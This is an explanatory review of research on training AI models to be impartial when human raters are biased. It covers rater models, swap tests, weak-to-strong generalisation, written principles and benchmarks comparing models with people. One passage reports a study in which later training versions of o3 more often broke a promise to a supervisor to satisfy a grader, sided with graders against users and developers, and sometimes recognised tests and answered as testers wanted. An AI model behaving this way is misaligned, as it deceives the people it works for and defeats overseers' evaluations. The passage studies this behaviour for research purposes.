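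The test can fail to detect a fixed bias. A user who overlooks some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success reacts to forced failures exactly as an unbiased user with worse options would. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether observation alone could reveal confirmation bias.

These results apply to moral ratings only by analogy. The simulated users were wrong about facts, and the result of each choice could have corrected them. A rater who compares a benefit to B with a benefit to C sees no result that could correct the comparison. Still, a rater's tendency to favor one group over another resembles the fixed bias, because it stays the same whatever the rater expects. A rater who undervalues C's five-point benefit by one point makes the same choices an impartial rater would make if the benefit were worth four points.

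Researchers could come closest to an intervention by showing raters good evidence that people in C feel losses as keenly as anyone else. Like debate, this could expose only prejudices that depend on false beliefs. Raters who did not change their scores might be explaining the evidence away, or they might accept it and still care less about C. Biechy and colleagues also say that researchers should never fabricate outcomes to test people. Under that rule, researchers could show raters only true evidence.

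### Assuming a model of the raters

A developer can make a normative assumption by specifying how raters make mistakes and working backwards from their choices. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) assume that each rater has a known level of consistency, β. (This is not the penalty weight β used in training a policy.) They multiply the difference between scores in the Bradley–Terry formula by β, so a rater with a higher β makes fewer mistakes.

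Less consistent raters can be more informative. If x is slightly better than y, a perfectly consistent rater always chooses x, so the choices don't show how close the two are. A rater who sometimes chooses y reveals that the difference is small.

This model accounts for random errors but not for consistent bias. When β is close to zero, the rater chooses almost at random, but no positive β makes the rater choose the worse option more often than the better one. If most raters from A choose A's benefit when B's is better, fitting the model to their choices will wrongly rank A's benefit higher.

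Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a similar result for people who act in an environment over time. They studied what happens when researchers apply the standard model, which has the same form, to people who do not quite fit it. If people take each available action at least some of the time, the model still identifies the best actions if and only if people take those most often. To get the whole ranking right, the model can be wrong only about how consistent people are.

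With raters from A, the standard model correctly ranks B's benefit above A's only when B's benefit is better by more than the raters' one-point bias.

The obvious remedy is a better model that includes the bias, but the developer might get the size of the bias wrong. Researchers disagree about how much harm a small mistake would do. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that a tiny difference between how people behave and how the model expects them to behave can lead to a very large error about what they value. However, their proof alters people's behaviour at exactly the points where the researcher happens to have data, and they consider this unlikely in practice. They also proved a more encouraging result:

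expected squared error in the inferred values ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of behaviour

Here c is a positive number that depends on how smoothly behaviour responds to values. The result requires, roughly, that once people have started to prefer an option, making it more valuable never makes them less inclined to choose it. Under this condition, a better model of behaviour lowers the upper bound on the error about values.

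Hong and colleagues tested the idea with ten people who steered a spacecraft towards a landing pad in a computer game. The players often crashed because they did not allow enough for gravity. The researchers' estimates of the pad's position improved as they made their model more like the players' steering.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are less optimistic. They measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank every course of action the same way and 0.5 means that they are nearly unrelated. If a researcher is even slightly wrong about how much a person discounts future rewards, the inferred reward function is not guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the person's actual one. They also criticise Hong and colleagues' measure of error, because two reward functions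 can be numerically very close but rank options in opposite orders. For example, one might put A's benefit 0.01 points ahead of B's, and the other might put B's 0.01 points ahead of A's. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a better measure would be useful.

These results are compatible, since Skalse and Abate describe the worst case and Hong and colleagues describe what seems to happen in ordinary ones. The more serious difficulty for a developer is that nobody can look up how much C's benefit is worth, whereas Hong and colleagues could check their estimates because they knew where the landing pad was.

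Suppose raters from A have a half-point bias toward A, but a developer assumes the bias is one point. The raters will value a benefit to A half a point more than an equal benefit to B. The developer will subtract a full point and conclude that B's benefit is worth half a point more. The corrected model will still fit the raters' choices perfectly, and a policy trained on its scores with a penalty weight of 0.1 will pick B's benefit over 99% of the time.

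### Giving less weight to suspect comparisons

Another approach judges the comparisons one at a time. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, had a language model estimate the probability D that a known cognitive bias had influenced a choice. They then set β separately for each comparison:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

Here θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. As a choice looks more biased, its β falls from near one to near zero, and its effect on the reward model goes from strong to slight.

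One study tested a new training method on questions that tend to trigger 29 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, in which people rely too heavily on the first piece of information they see. The simulated raters chose the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. Training a language model on these choices in the usual way reduced its accuracy from 42.4% to about 1.7%. With the new method, its accuracy was 67.6%. When the raters chose the biased answer five times as often as the correct one, accuracy with the new method was still 53.5%.

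This result is impressive because three quarters of the training choices were wrong. It shows that a model trained on mostly biased choices need not reproduce the bias if something outside those choices can recognise it. But the method worked only for biases that the judging model could detect. For the 21 biases it identified with more than 85% accuracy, the trained model improved by more than 80 percentage points over ordinary training. For the four it identified with less than 55% accuracy, the improvement was at most one percentage point. The researchers also used questions with known answers to choose k and θ, and used labelled examples of each bias to find and reverse the judging model's systematic mistakes.

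Horter and colleagues left out questions about stereotyping because they regard it as a social bias rather than a cognitive one. Such questions matter most for impartiality and are harder, because they often have no answer key. Suppose raters from A compare equal benefits to B and C, and choose B's 73% of the time and C's 27%. If the developer gives full weight to choices in favour of C and a weight of about 0.37 to choices in favour of B, the reward model will score the two benefits equally. With a higher weight on the choices for B, it will still score B's benefit above C's, and with a lower one it will score C's above B's. To choose the right weight, the developer has to know that the benefits are equal, which is the point in dispute.

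Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism. They reply that they do so only where decades of psychological experiments have shown that people reason badly. That defence is good for errors in probability, where a mathematician can prove an answer wrong. It is much weaker for a rater who favours their own country, since an experiment can measure that preference but cannot show that it is irrational.

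### Asking people about one another

People are poor at recognising their own bias. In a sample of more than 600 Americans, over 85% thought they were less biased than the average American, and only one person thought they were more biased. The psychologist Emily Pronin and two colleagues named this tendency the *bias blind spot*. People who make better decisions in general are no less prone to it.

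Pronin and Matthew Kugler suggested an explanation. People judge whether someone else is biased by looking at what that person does, but they judge themselves by searching their own thoughts for a biased motive. They usually find none, because most biases work unconsciously. In one experiment, participants thought aloud while considering whether they had been biased. They convinced themselves that they probably had not been, but they did not persuade observers who heard the recordings.

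So a developer would probably learn more by having raters from B review the choices of raters from A than by having raters from A review their own. This would use the shared assumptions about human error that Armstrong and Mindermann described, without anyone having to write them down.

Yet people also tend to accuse anyone who disagrees with them of bias. In the example, a rater from B thinks B's benefit is worth a point more than A's. To this rater, a rater from A seems biased by two points instead of one, and an impartial rater seems biased against B by one point. If raters from A and B review each other, the developer learns only that they are two points apart, which it already knew. Taking the midpoint would give the right answer, but only because both groups' biases are the same size in the example.

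Reviewers from A and B would also miss their shared bias against C, because a low score for C looks correct to them. Reviewers from C would notice the bias but might exaggerate it. People also sometimes disagree about what counts as an error. Armstrong and Mindermann cite one body of research in which Americans and Indians systematically explained the same behaviour differently, and a study in which people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

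### Standards that raters accept

A developer could also ask raters about general rules. Raters might say that a patient's nationality should not affect how quickly the patient gets help. If their choices nevertheless favour patients from A, the developer can treat the rule as the raters' considered view and the preference as a mistake. This method borrows from reflective equilibrium, except that the developer rather than the rater decides whether to revise the judgment or the principle.

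When raters endorse the rule, the developer can judge their choices by a standard they accept, which reduces the risk of paternalism. However, the theorem applies to what people say as well as what they choose. Raters might endorse the rule only because it sounds respectable, while their choices express what they really care about. To use the rule, the developer has to assume that the raters' endorsement is better evidence of their values than their choices are. This assumption seems reasonable for medical help, since few people would openly defend favouring patients by nationality. But it does not help with raters who say that outsiders matter less and choose accordingly.

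For factual questions, the truth can serve as the standard. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* measures raters' bias using pairs of answers, one that agrees with the user's mistaken view and one that is true. Raters who favour the agreeable answer when the two are otherwise equal are biased, whatever their reasons. The paper also proposes a way to investigate the cause. If raters mainly reward answers that match their own beliefs, the bias should be strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answers. A developer could test this by varying who rates the answers. The test could help explain the bias, but the bias counts as an error only because raters ought to prefer true answers.

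### What a swap test can establish

A developer can find out whether a rater's verdict depends on who benefits, even when nobody can say what the correct answer is. Suppose two people need the same treatment, and one would gain 5.5 points from it and the other 5. In the first version, the person who would gain more is in group A and the other is in group B. In the second version, they swap groups and nothing else changes.

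| | Chooses the person who would gain more, if that person is from A | Chooses the person who would gain more, if that person is from B |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial rater | 62% | 62% |
| Rater from A | 82% | 38% |

The impartial rater judges by the size of the benefit in both versions, while the verdicts of the rater from A change with the group. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the choices of the rater from A, the developer can calculate the size of the bias. The natural logarithm of the odds is 1.5 in the first version and −0.5 in the second, and half the difference between them is one point. The benefit's true value cancels out in the subtraction, so the developer doesn't need an answer key.

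This finding is much more secure than an estimate of the raters' hidden values, but it does not show that the one-point tilt is wrong. A parent deciding which of two children to pick up from school would also fail a swap test if one of the children were their own, and few people would call that a bias. At St George's, the swap test established that the program used sex and race, but the conclusion that it should not have used them rested on the law.

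Deciding what to keep fixed also involves moral and factual judgments. If two patients differ in age, swapping their ages might change how many years of life the treatment would give each. A rater whose verdict then changes might be responding to the years of life gained rather than discriminating by age. Someone has to decide which differences are legitimate reasons before the test can be used to identify bias.

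Similar reasoning applies to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's hypothesis that stress shifts raters' verdicts. Even if a test confirmed the shift, we would have to assume that a rater's stress is irrelevant to which answer is better before we could call the new verdicts distorted. Hardly anyone would dispute that assumption, but many people would dispute a similar assumption about loyalty to a country.

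For some decisions, a developer who has a norm and a swap test doesn't need to know whether a rater values both groups equally but has a bias, or sincerely values one group more. Suppose people have agreed that a system should ignore group membership when it decides who gets medical help. If a rater from A favors A by one point, the system should not reproduce that tilt, whatever its source, and the developer can measure it and subtract it. The developer still has to assume that raters generally prefer larger benefits to smaller ones, because otherwise the reversed values would fit the verdicts just as well. But this assumption and the agreed norm are far less demanding than a complete theory of how people go wrong.

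The same method could reveal the bias against C, even though every rater shares it and none comes from C. Raters from A would treat a benefit to B differently from an identical benefit to C, and the test would measure the difference. But the developer would have to think of including C in the test and, if the raters defended their verdicts, decide whether to overrule all of them.

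## Whether a capable learner can generalise beyond biased supervision

A swap test finds a bias only if a developer thinks to look for it. Developers would have an easier task if a capable model could learn an impartial norm from biased raters without anyone listing the biases, and some researchers hope for something like this. Before raters compare any answers, a language model has learned to predict an enormous amount of text, including court judgments, arguments about discrimination and stories told from an outsider's point of view. It has probably formed some representation of both fair treatment and what people in group A tend to prefer. In these researchers' view, feedback only has to indicate that the model should apply the concept of fairness it already has.

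Suppose raters from A judge 100 comparisons. Ninety of their verdicts fit an impartial rule, and the other ten wrongly go against C. A learner with no prior concept of fairness could only build a rule from the verdicts, including the prejudiced ones. A pretrained model might already have a concept of fairness that fits the 90 verdicts, and treat the other ten as mistakes. People seem to do something similar. Children often learn what "fair" means from their parents and then object when their parents are unfair.

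### Small models supervising large ones

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this idea at OpenAI. They wanted to know whether people could supervise systems more capable than themselves, which nobody could study directly at the time, so they had small language models supervise large ones. The experiment had three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct answers, then have it label new examples, which it does with some mistakes.
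2. Train a large pretrained model, the student, on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could have done.

They measured success with the formula

performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

where the ceiling is the accuracy of the copy trained on correct answers. A score of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor, and a score of 1 means that the supervisor's mistakes cost it nothing. In one test with images, an old classifier called AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time. A stronger model trained on AlexNet's labels was right 64.2% of the time, and the same model trained on correct labels reached 74.9%. The student therefore recovered 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, or about 42%.

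Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every setting, an effect the researchers called weak-to-strong generalisation. On 22 sets of language questions, some about ethics, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was a GPT-2-level model. The researchers also tried rewarding students for confident answers, even when these contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

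The results were much weaker for reward modelling, the task closest to learning a norm from raters. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. They did better when first trained on the text of the answers, without the raters' preferences. When the researchers also stopped training at the best moment, students recovered 30–40%, but the researchers could identify that moment only by checking against correct answers.

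In the reward-modelling task, Burns and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched the choices of the people who had rated ChatGPT's outputs. A student that recovered the whole performance gap would therefore have reproduced those people's preferences, including any favouritism, better than the small model did. The task tested whether a student can correct a small model's mistakes in predicting raters' choices, not whether it can correct the raters' own mistakes.

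### Which errors a student inherits

Researchers have since worked out much of why a student can outperform the labels it learns from. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, summarise one key explanation, which is that a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. In the simplest case they analyse, a student with unlimited labels finds the closest match to them among the rules it can represent. Then

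supervisor's error = representable error + unrepresentable error

student's error = representable error + A

Each term is an average of squared errors, and A is the error the student would have made with correct labels. The student beats its supervisor when the supervisor's errors that it cannot represent are larger than A. Li and Cai compare two supervisors that each have an average squared error of 5. The student's error is 3 when it cannot represent the supervisor's largest errors and 6 when it can.

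The equations separate noise from bias. Suppose a rater scores benefits to C one point too low on average, with random variation that has a standard deviation of two points. The average squared error is 1 for the bias plus 4 for the noise, or 5 in total. A student that can represent both the true values and membership of C will filter out the noise and keep the bias, so its error falls to 1. If we apply Burns and colleagues' formula to these errors, the student has recovered 80% of the gap, even though it still discounts benefits to C as much as the rater did.

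The most accurate rater may be the wrong one to learn from. Suppose one rater always scores benefits to C exactly one point too low, which gives an average squared error of 1. Another rater is impartial but erratic, with scores that have a standard deviation of two points, which gives an average squared error of 4. A developer who picked raters by accuracy would choose the first. But with enough labels, a learner trained on the second rater would learn the true value of benefits to C, while one trained on the first would still score them a point too low.

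The developer has to tell the supervisors' errors apart to make the better choice, but Li and Cai prove that the supervisors' answers alone are not always enough to do this. They construct two worlds where each of two supervisors answers every question the same way in both. Weighting the supervisors 5/8 and 3/8 produces the best student in one world, and reversing those weights produces the best student in the other. Comparing supervisors, like comparing raters, does not reveal an error they all share.

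Correct labels for a sample of cases would solve the problem. The number of correct labels needed to choose among supervisors depends on how much the supervisors' answers leave unresolved, not on the size of the student. The number of supervisors limits how much can be left unresolved. This is encouraging, because a developer could realistically have a careful panel deliberate about a small set of cases. But the developer would have to accept the panel's verdicts on C as correct, and the theory provides no basis for doing so. *Trust Functions* (2026) proposes training a system to judge when to trust a weak teacher, which raises the same question of who decides that a label about C is wrong.

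Li and Cai's results apply to simple learners whose predictions are weighted sums of fixed features, but other accounts agree about consistent errors. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, proved that

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement + ε

Here disagreement measures how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's. The remainder ε shrinks as the student's predictions approach the average of those its possible teachers would make, and that average keeps whatever the teachers have in common. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) partly supports the optimists by showing that pretraining can start a student close enough to the right answer to surpass its supervisor, provided the supervisor's systematic bias stays below a limit. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) notes that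 a student trained to match a biased teacher can keep the teacher's errors however much data it has.

More labels can even do harm. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) considers students with no more capacity than their teachers and finds that having few labels can help, because a student then cannot copy its teacher exactly. Burns and colleagues likewise expected that a student given unlimited labels would imitate its supervisor perfectly and so not improve on it. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, they often saw its accuracy rise early in training and then fall as it learned the supervisor's mistakes.

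### Why a consistent prejudice is easy to copy

Burns and colleagues also tested how the pattern of a supervisor's errors affects the student. They flipped some correct labels, keeping the error rate the same but varying which examples were wrong. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training. Students learned the errors much faster when they fell on the longest questions, presumably because length is easy to detect.

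In an extreme version, the researchers added the supervisor's opinion of the answer to every question, so the student could imitate its supervisor just by reading the question. The average share of the gap recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2%. For students rewarded for confident answers, it fell from around 80% to about 5%.

A prejudice against C resembles the errors on long questions more than the random ones. To copy it, a model needs only one extra number, the point that raters deduct when the beneficiary belongs to C. An impartial judgment of the same case might depend on how badly each person needs help, what they were promised and what the help would achieve. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) builds a similar contrast into its theory, which treats the features that determine the right answer as complex and those that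 identify a group as simple.

Imitation may also be a bigger danger with human supervisors than with small models. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did, which supports the optimistic view. But nobody had pretrained those students to predict what a small model would answer. Pretraining on human text gives a model a lot of practice at predicting people, so it may reproduce a rater's prejudices much more easily.

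### Groups that are rare in the data

Liu and colleagues studied supervision in which one group appears less often than another. They used image datasets in which an irrelevant feature usually accompanies the right answer. In one dataset, 95% of the birds appear against their usual background, so a classifier can do well by detecting water instead of identifying the bird. In another, nearly all the young faces are women's and nearly all the old ones are men's. The exceptions make up the minority group. A teacher model learns from correctly labelled images and then labels new images for a stronger student model.

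The researchers' theory gives an exact answer about when the student outperforms its teacher. If the two models represent the groups very differently, the student's extra error from these misleading associations is proportional to

(minority share of student's data − minority share of teacher's data)²

When the minority makes up the same share of the teacher's data and the student's, the student always outperforms its teacher, given enough labels. When the shares differ, the student may do worse than its teacher however many labels it has. This can happen, for example, if the minority makes up 40% of the teacher's data and 10% of the student's, and the groups are easy to tell apart.

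The theory implies that giving a student more minority examples can reduce its advantage over a teacher that saw few of them. Liu and colleagues tested this with ten pairs of models on each of four image collections. When the teacher had learned from unbalanced data, balancing the student's data reduced this advantage in 32 of 40 comparisons. A teacher is less reliable on a mix of cases unlike the one it learned from, so the student received more bad labels. When the teacher's own data were balanced, giving the student more minority examples helped in 36 of 40 comparisons.

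If comparisons involving C are rare, a developer should make sure the raters learn more about C before having them, or a reward model trained on their choices, label many more such comparisons.

However, the assurance about equal shares does not extend to prejudice. In the theory, the teacher learns from labels that are correct apart from random noise, and it makes mistakes because it has seen too few examples. More comparisons will not correct the prejudice of raters who care less about C.

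Liu and colleagues also propose a remedy for unequal shares that does not require knowing who belongs to which group. They retrained each student on the cases about which it was most confident, with a smaller penalty for contradicting labels. This improved accuracy in 67 of 70 tests. When the teacher's data had been unbalanced, the confident cases came almost entirely from the majority, so the method seems to work partly by discarding the minority's cases. Accuracy on the worst-served group still rose, by an average of 21% in relative terms for the bird images, so in these tests the discarding was less of a problem for C than it might seem.

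The paper warns that, under some conditions, balancing the student's data makes its errors equal for both groups despite its teacher's bias, but can also make the student less accurate. A developer who checked only whether the errors were equal might therefore choose a student that served both groups worse.

### Predicting the rater

Sceptics can argue that training fails to filter out a bias and also rewards a model for predicting the raters' consistent errors instead of applying the intended norm, as in the example with raters only from A. Burns and colleagues name this failure after the "human simulator" of earlier theoretical work, a system that gives the answer a person would give instead of its own best answer.

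In that example, the raters' version of the norm had an average error only about 0.11 lower than the impartial version's, but this advantage accumulates over many comparisons. By Bayes' rule, n comparisons multiply the odds in favour of the raters' version by about exp(0.11n). Suppose pretraining makes the impartial norm 1,000 times as likely as the raters' version. The two become equally likely after about 62 comparisons, and after 200 the raters' version is about four million times as likely as the impartial one.

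Training a neural network is not the same as applying Bayes' rule, so these numbers are only illustrative. They do show that the optimist needs a strong initial preference for the impartial norm and few comparisons in which raters are biased. Developers have some control over the comparisons, and could collect feedback mainly on questions in which raters have no stake or prejudice, then rely on the model to extend the norm to other questions.

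Burns and colleagues tried something similar with chess, training models only on easy puzzles. The models improved on somewhat harder puzzles, but on the hardest they did no better than before, and sometimes slightly worse. Asking more questions about C would help only if the raters judged those questions well. Delphi's developers reduced its bias by asking crowdworkers more questions about race and gender, which seems to conflict with the plan, but those crowdworkers apparently judged the questions well once asked.

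Predicting raters' judgments is known to produce sycophancy, and greater capability does not prevent this, because a more capable model can work out a person's opinions from fewer clues.

Reinforcement learning may also make a model more responsive to whatever scores it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI studied this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewarded completing the task and that OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

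| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the grader's supposed wishes grew from 16 percentage points to 78, although the leaders' supposed wishes were always the opposite. The model also sided increasingly with the grader against users and developers on 14 other coding tests, though the trend varied in strength. Its choices between authorities that were not graders changed comparatively little.

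The study did not measure favouritism between groups, and released models receive safety training that these versions lacked. Still, it identifies a way for a model to seem impartial without having an impartial norm. A model like the late version would treat C fairly when it believed its grader valued fairness, but might not otherwise. As long as the grader is impartial, training cannot distinguish this model from one that treats C fairly for its own sake. A swap test may not distinguish them either, because models sometimes recognise a test and answer as they think the testers want, as Højmark and colleagues found.

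### Written principles

Developers can state the right concept instead of relying on labels to indicate it. In the original version of Constitutional AI, a model criticised and revised its own answers using one randomly chosen principle at a time, and developers used the results as training data. A principle such as "give equal weight to the interests of people in C" explicitly distinguishes the intended norm from the raters' version, which the raters' choices may never do.

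This does not remove people's influence. Burns and colleagues point out that Constitutional AI still began with a round of ordinary human feedback. A model also has to interpret the principle by judging what counts as an interest and when two interests are equal, and it learned what those words mean from text whose authors may have discounted C.

*The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell et al., 2023) provides early evidence that naming a concept such as bias in an instruction can help a model avoid it. In three experiments, Anthropic researchers told models trained on human feedback to avoid harmful outputs. Models with at least about 22 billion parameters could do this, and the ability usually improved with size and with further training on human feedback. The researchers attribute it to two skills, following instructions and learning complex concepts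 such as stereotyping and discrimination. If they are right, feedback from imperfect raters can make a model better at following an instruction to be less biased, even if it also teaches the model some of the raters' biases.

Other researchers disputed how far this ability extends. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) reported it in models below the 22-billion-parameter threshold. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) argued that models were not morally sensitive and could not use outside feedback effectively when correcting themselves. These experiments used models much weaker than today's, so they are a poor guide to current limits.

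More recent work tests whether models can follow principles that their training did not emphasise. In *Reflect*, by Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a model writes an answer with a list of principles in view, then scores the answer from 1 to 5 on each principle. If any score is below 3, the model criticises and revises the answer. The method requires no further training and was particularly good at reducing rare but serious violations. *Reflect* also reports that models are better at noticing violations than at avoiding them. A model might therefore correct favouritism in its own draft that it had learned from its raters.

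Most of the same team then trained models to do this kind of reasoning better. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 125 principles for training and kept 16 others for testing. They drew the principles from people's statements about how AI systems should behave, such as that responses should be friendly. Each training question came with a random selection of principles, so a model could not succeed by memorising one fixed set. On the 16 test principles, a language model judge preferred the trained models' answers 82.5–94.7% of the time over answers from models that had only been given the principles as instructions. The advantage extended to professional standards in medicine and finance, which the training had not covered.

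This is better evidence for the optimists than the experiments on reward modelling, because the models applied a general skill to norms that nobody had taught them. A developer could write a principle about C that no rater had considered, and a model trained this way would probably follow it fairly well. But the skill also works for principles that favour some people over others. The researchers found that openly harmful principles did not undermine the models' safety training, but they did not test whether a model would reject a milder rule, such as one that gives local people's interests slightly more weight.

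Whoever writes the principles may share the raters' bias. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic acknowledges this problem and writes that it does not want Claude's ethics to be limited by the values listed in the document, by Anthropic's own mistakes or by those of its time and place. It considers the whole record of human culture, history and philosophy a better ethical resource than anything it could write. Yet it also wants Claude to behave conventionally by default, even when Claude's reasoning leads to unusual conclusions. If Claude comes to see further than people do, Anthropic hopes that it will use legitimate argument to help them see further too.

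This approach is sensible because raters would object to an unusually impartial norm as much as to a faulty one. If a model argues for giving C more weight, people can examine its reasons before it acts on them. Until they accept the argument, however, the model will keep treating C conventionally, and perhaps unfairly. The document also only states an aim, so it is not evidence that training has produced a model with better ethics than the document's authors.

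### Values from pretraining

The optimists' argument requires what a model learned in pretraining to survive the feedback that follows. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that some of it does. They examined ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma families of language models. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score each reward model gave to every word or word fragment in its vocabulary.

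In earlier work with this method, one Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while a Llama-based one gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom". The same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The new study used 54 versions of the question and lists of words that psychologists associate with particular values. Llama-based models gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "friends". The differences were medium-sized by the usual statistical standard.

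The researchers traced this difference to the language models as they were before any training on preferences. It appeared in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models they compared, and it generally grew with model size. When they trained their own reward models with the same data and settings, the difference was surprisingly durable.

When the question was about good things, Llama-based models ranked words about fairness and authority higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Partialists and impartialists disagree about how much weight loyalty and fairness should have, so a developer who chooses a base model may be taking a side without knowing it. The evidence is limited, because the pattern was less clear when the question was about bad things, and a preference for the word "loyalty" may have little effect on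 how a model shares out benefits.

These findings support both sides. If a model's pretrained concept of fairness is as durable as its preference for "Freedom" or "Love", feedback from partial raters may not overwrite it. But an undesirable leaning could be equally durable, even with impartial raters. For example, people in C may have written little of the training text, and other people may have written about C mainly with suspicion. In the Bayes' rule calculation, the initial odds of 1,000 to 1 would then favour a prejudice against C, and impartial raters would need many comparisons to overcome it.

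A developer could look for such leanings by training reward models from several base models on the same feedback and examining the cases where they disagree. This would reveal a leaning peculiar to Llama or Gemma, but would miss a bias against C that both had learned from similar text.

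## Whether present models are more impartial than people

Even if training could produce a norm more impartial than the raters, researchers have to test models to find out whether it has. Several studies have put moral questions to both language models and people, but few measured impartiality directly, and their human participants were not the people who had rated the models' outputs. It is therefore hard to rely on some of their main results, which suggest that models are already more even-handed than people.

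### What a fair comparison needs

Testing whether models are more impartial than people requires asking both the same questions. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet dilemmas from earlier studies of people, with the original wording, options and rating scales. When a model refused on the grounds that it had no moral preferences, the researchers told it to choose anyway.

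Identical wording does not make the test equal, however, because models can react to details that people ignore. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' verdicts could change when the options were called "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". The paper concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments could not be upheld. Researchers therefore need to ask each question in several forms and check that the answer stays the same.

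Studies also need to test principles and choices separately, because models, like raters, may endorse a rule and then choose against it. A model was trained on many statements that all lives count equally and can easily repeat them, so its agreement is weak evidence of how it would divide a benefit between A and C.

The best human baseline would be the model's own raters. Suppose the public favours its own group by one point, a model's raters do so by 0.3 points because the developer chose them carefully, and the model does so by 0.5 points. The model is more impartial than the public but less impartial than its raters. Comparing it only with the public would make it look as though training had removed partiality when it had added some.

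Companies rarely let outsiders test their raters, and recruiting people is expensive, so some researchers use a language model to simulate human respondents, which is a poor substitute. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) tested models as recent as Claude Fable 5.1 in this role and found both tendencies. Simulated people would therefore be an unrealistically virtuous baseline for comparison with a model.

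### Different, more uniform or more impartial

A model can differ from people without being more impartial than they are. It can also be more uniform, giving the same verdict where people would give a variety. The example of groups A, B and C, with benefits again worth five points each, shows how these properties can occur separately.

| | Benefit to A | Benefit to B | Benefit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
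| Rater from A | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Rater from B | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Contrary model | 4 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Uniform model | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Impartial model | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The contrary model's scores differ most from the raters', but they favour C by 1.5 points. Unlike the raters, who disagree about A and B, the uniform model always gives the same scores, but it is exactly as partial as a rater from A. Only the last model treats the groups equally. Its scores also differ from the raters', so measuring only the distance between models and people would not distinguish it from the contrary model.

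The Moral Machine, a well-known survey, asked people whom a self-driving car should spare, and on average they preferred to spare people of high social status. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* compares models with people on nine such preferences, including ones about gender, age, fitness and status. A model that gave status no weight would look less aligned with people but would be more impartial, because it would not share their favouritism.

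### Agreement with impartial principles

The study that comes closest to directly testing whether present models are more impartial than people uses the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a psychology questionnaire. People rate their agreement with nine statements on a scale of 1 to 7. Five statements measure *impartial beneficence*, the view that we should promote everyone's welfare equally, even at a cost to ourselves. One of these five is that it is wrong to keep money you don't really need if you could donate it to effective causes. The remaining four of the nine measure acceptance of *instrumental harm*, which means harming some people for the greater good.

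Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025), in *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, put these statements to 15 models. They used six versions of the instructions, some with the scale reversed, and asked each version ten times. They compared the averages with those of 282 people from an earlier study, most of whom had attended college. These are some of the results:

| | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
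|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 | 2.42 |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 5.82 | 1.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.58 | 3.22 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.01 | 2.02 |
| **People** | **3.65** | **3.31** |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |

Marraffini and colleagues conclude that most models strongly endorse impartial beneficence. The small ones do, and five of them scored above 5. But GPT-4 scored almost exactly the same as people, and Gemini Pro 1.5 and Claude 3 Opus scored significantly lower. The researchers also note this difference by size. If it reflects a real trend, the more capable models of the time were no more committed to impartial beneficence than the public. The human figure seems fairly reliable, since a study of 15,420 people in ten Latin American countries found an average of 3.88.

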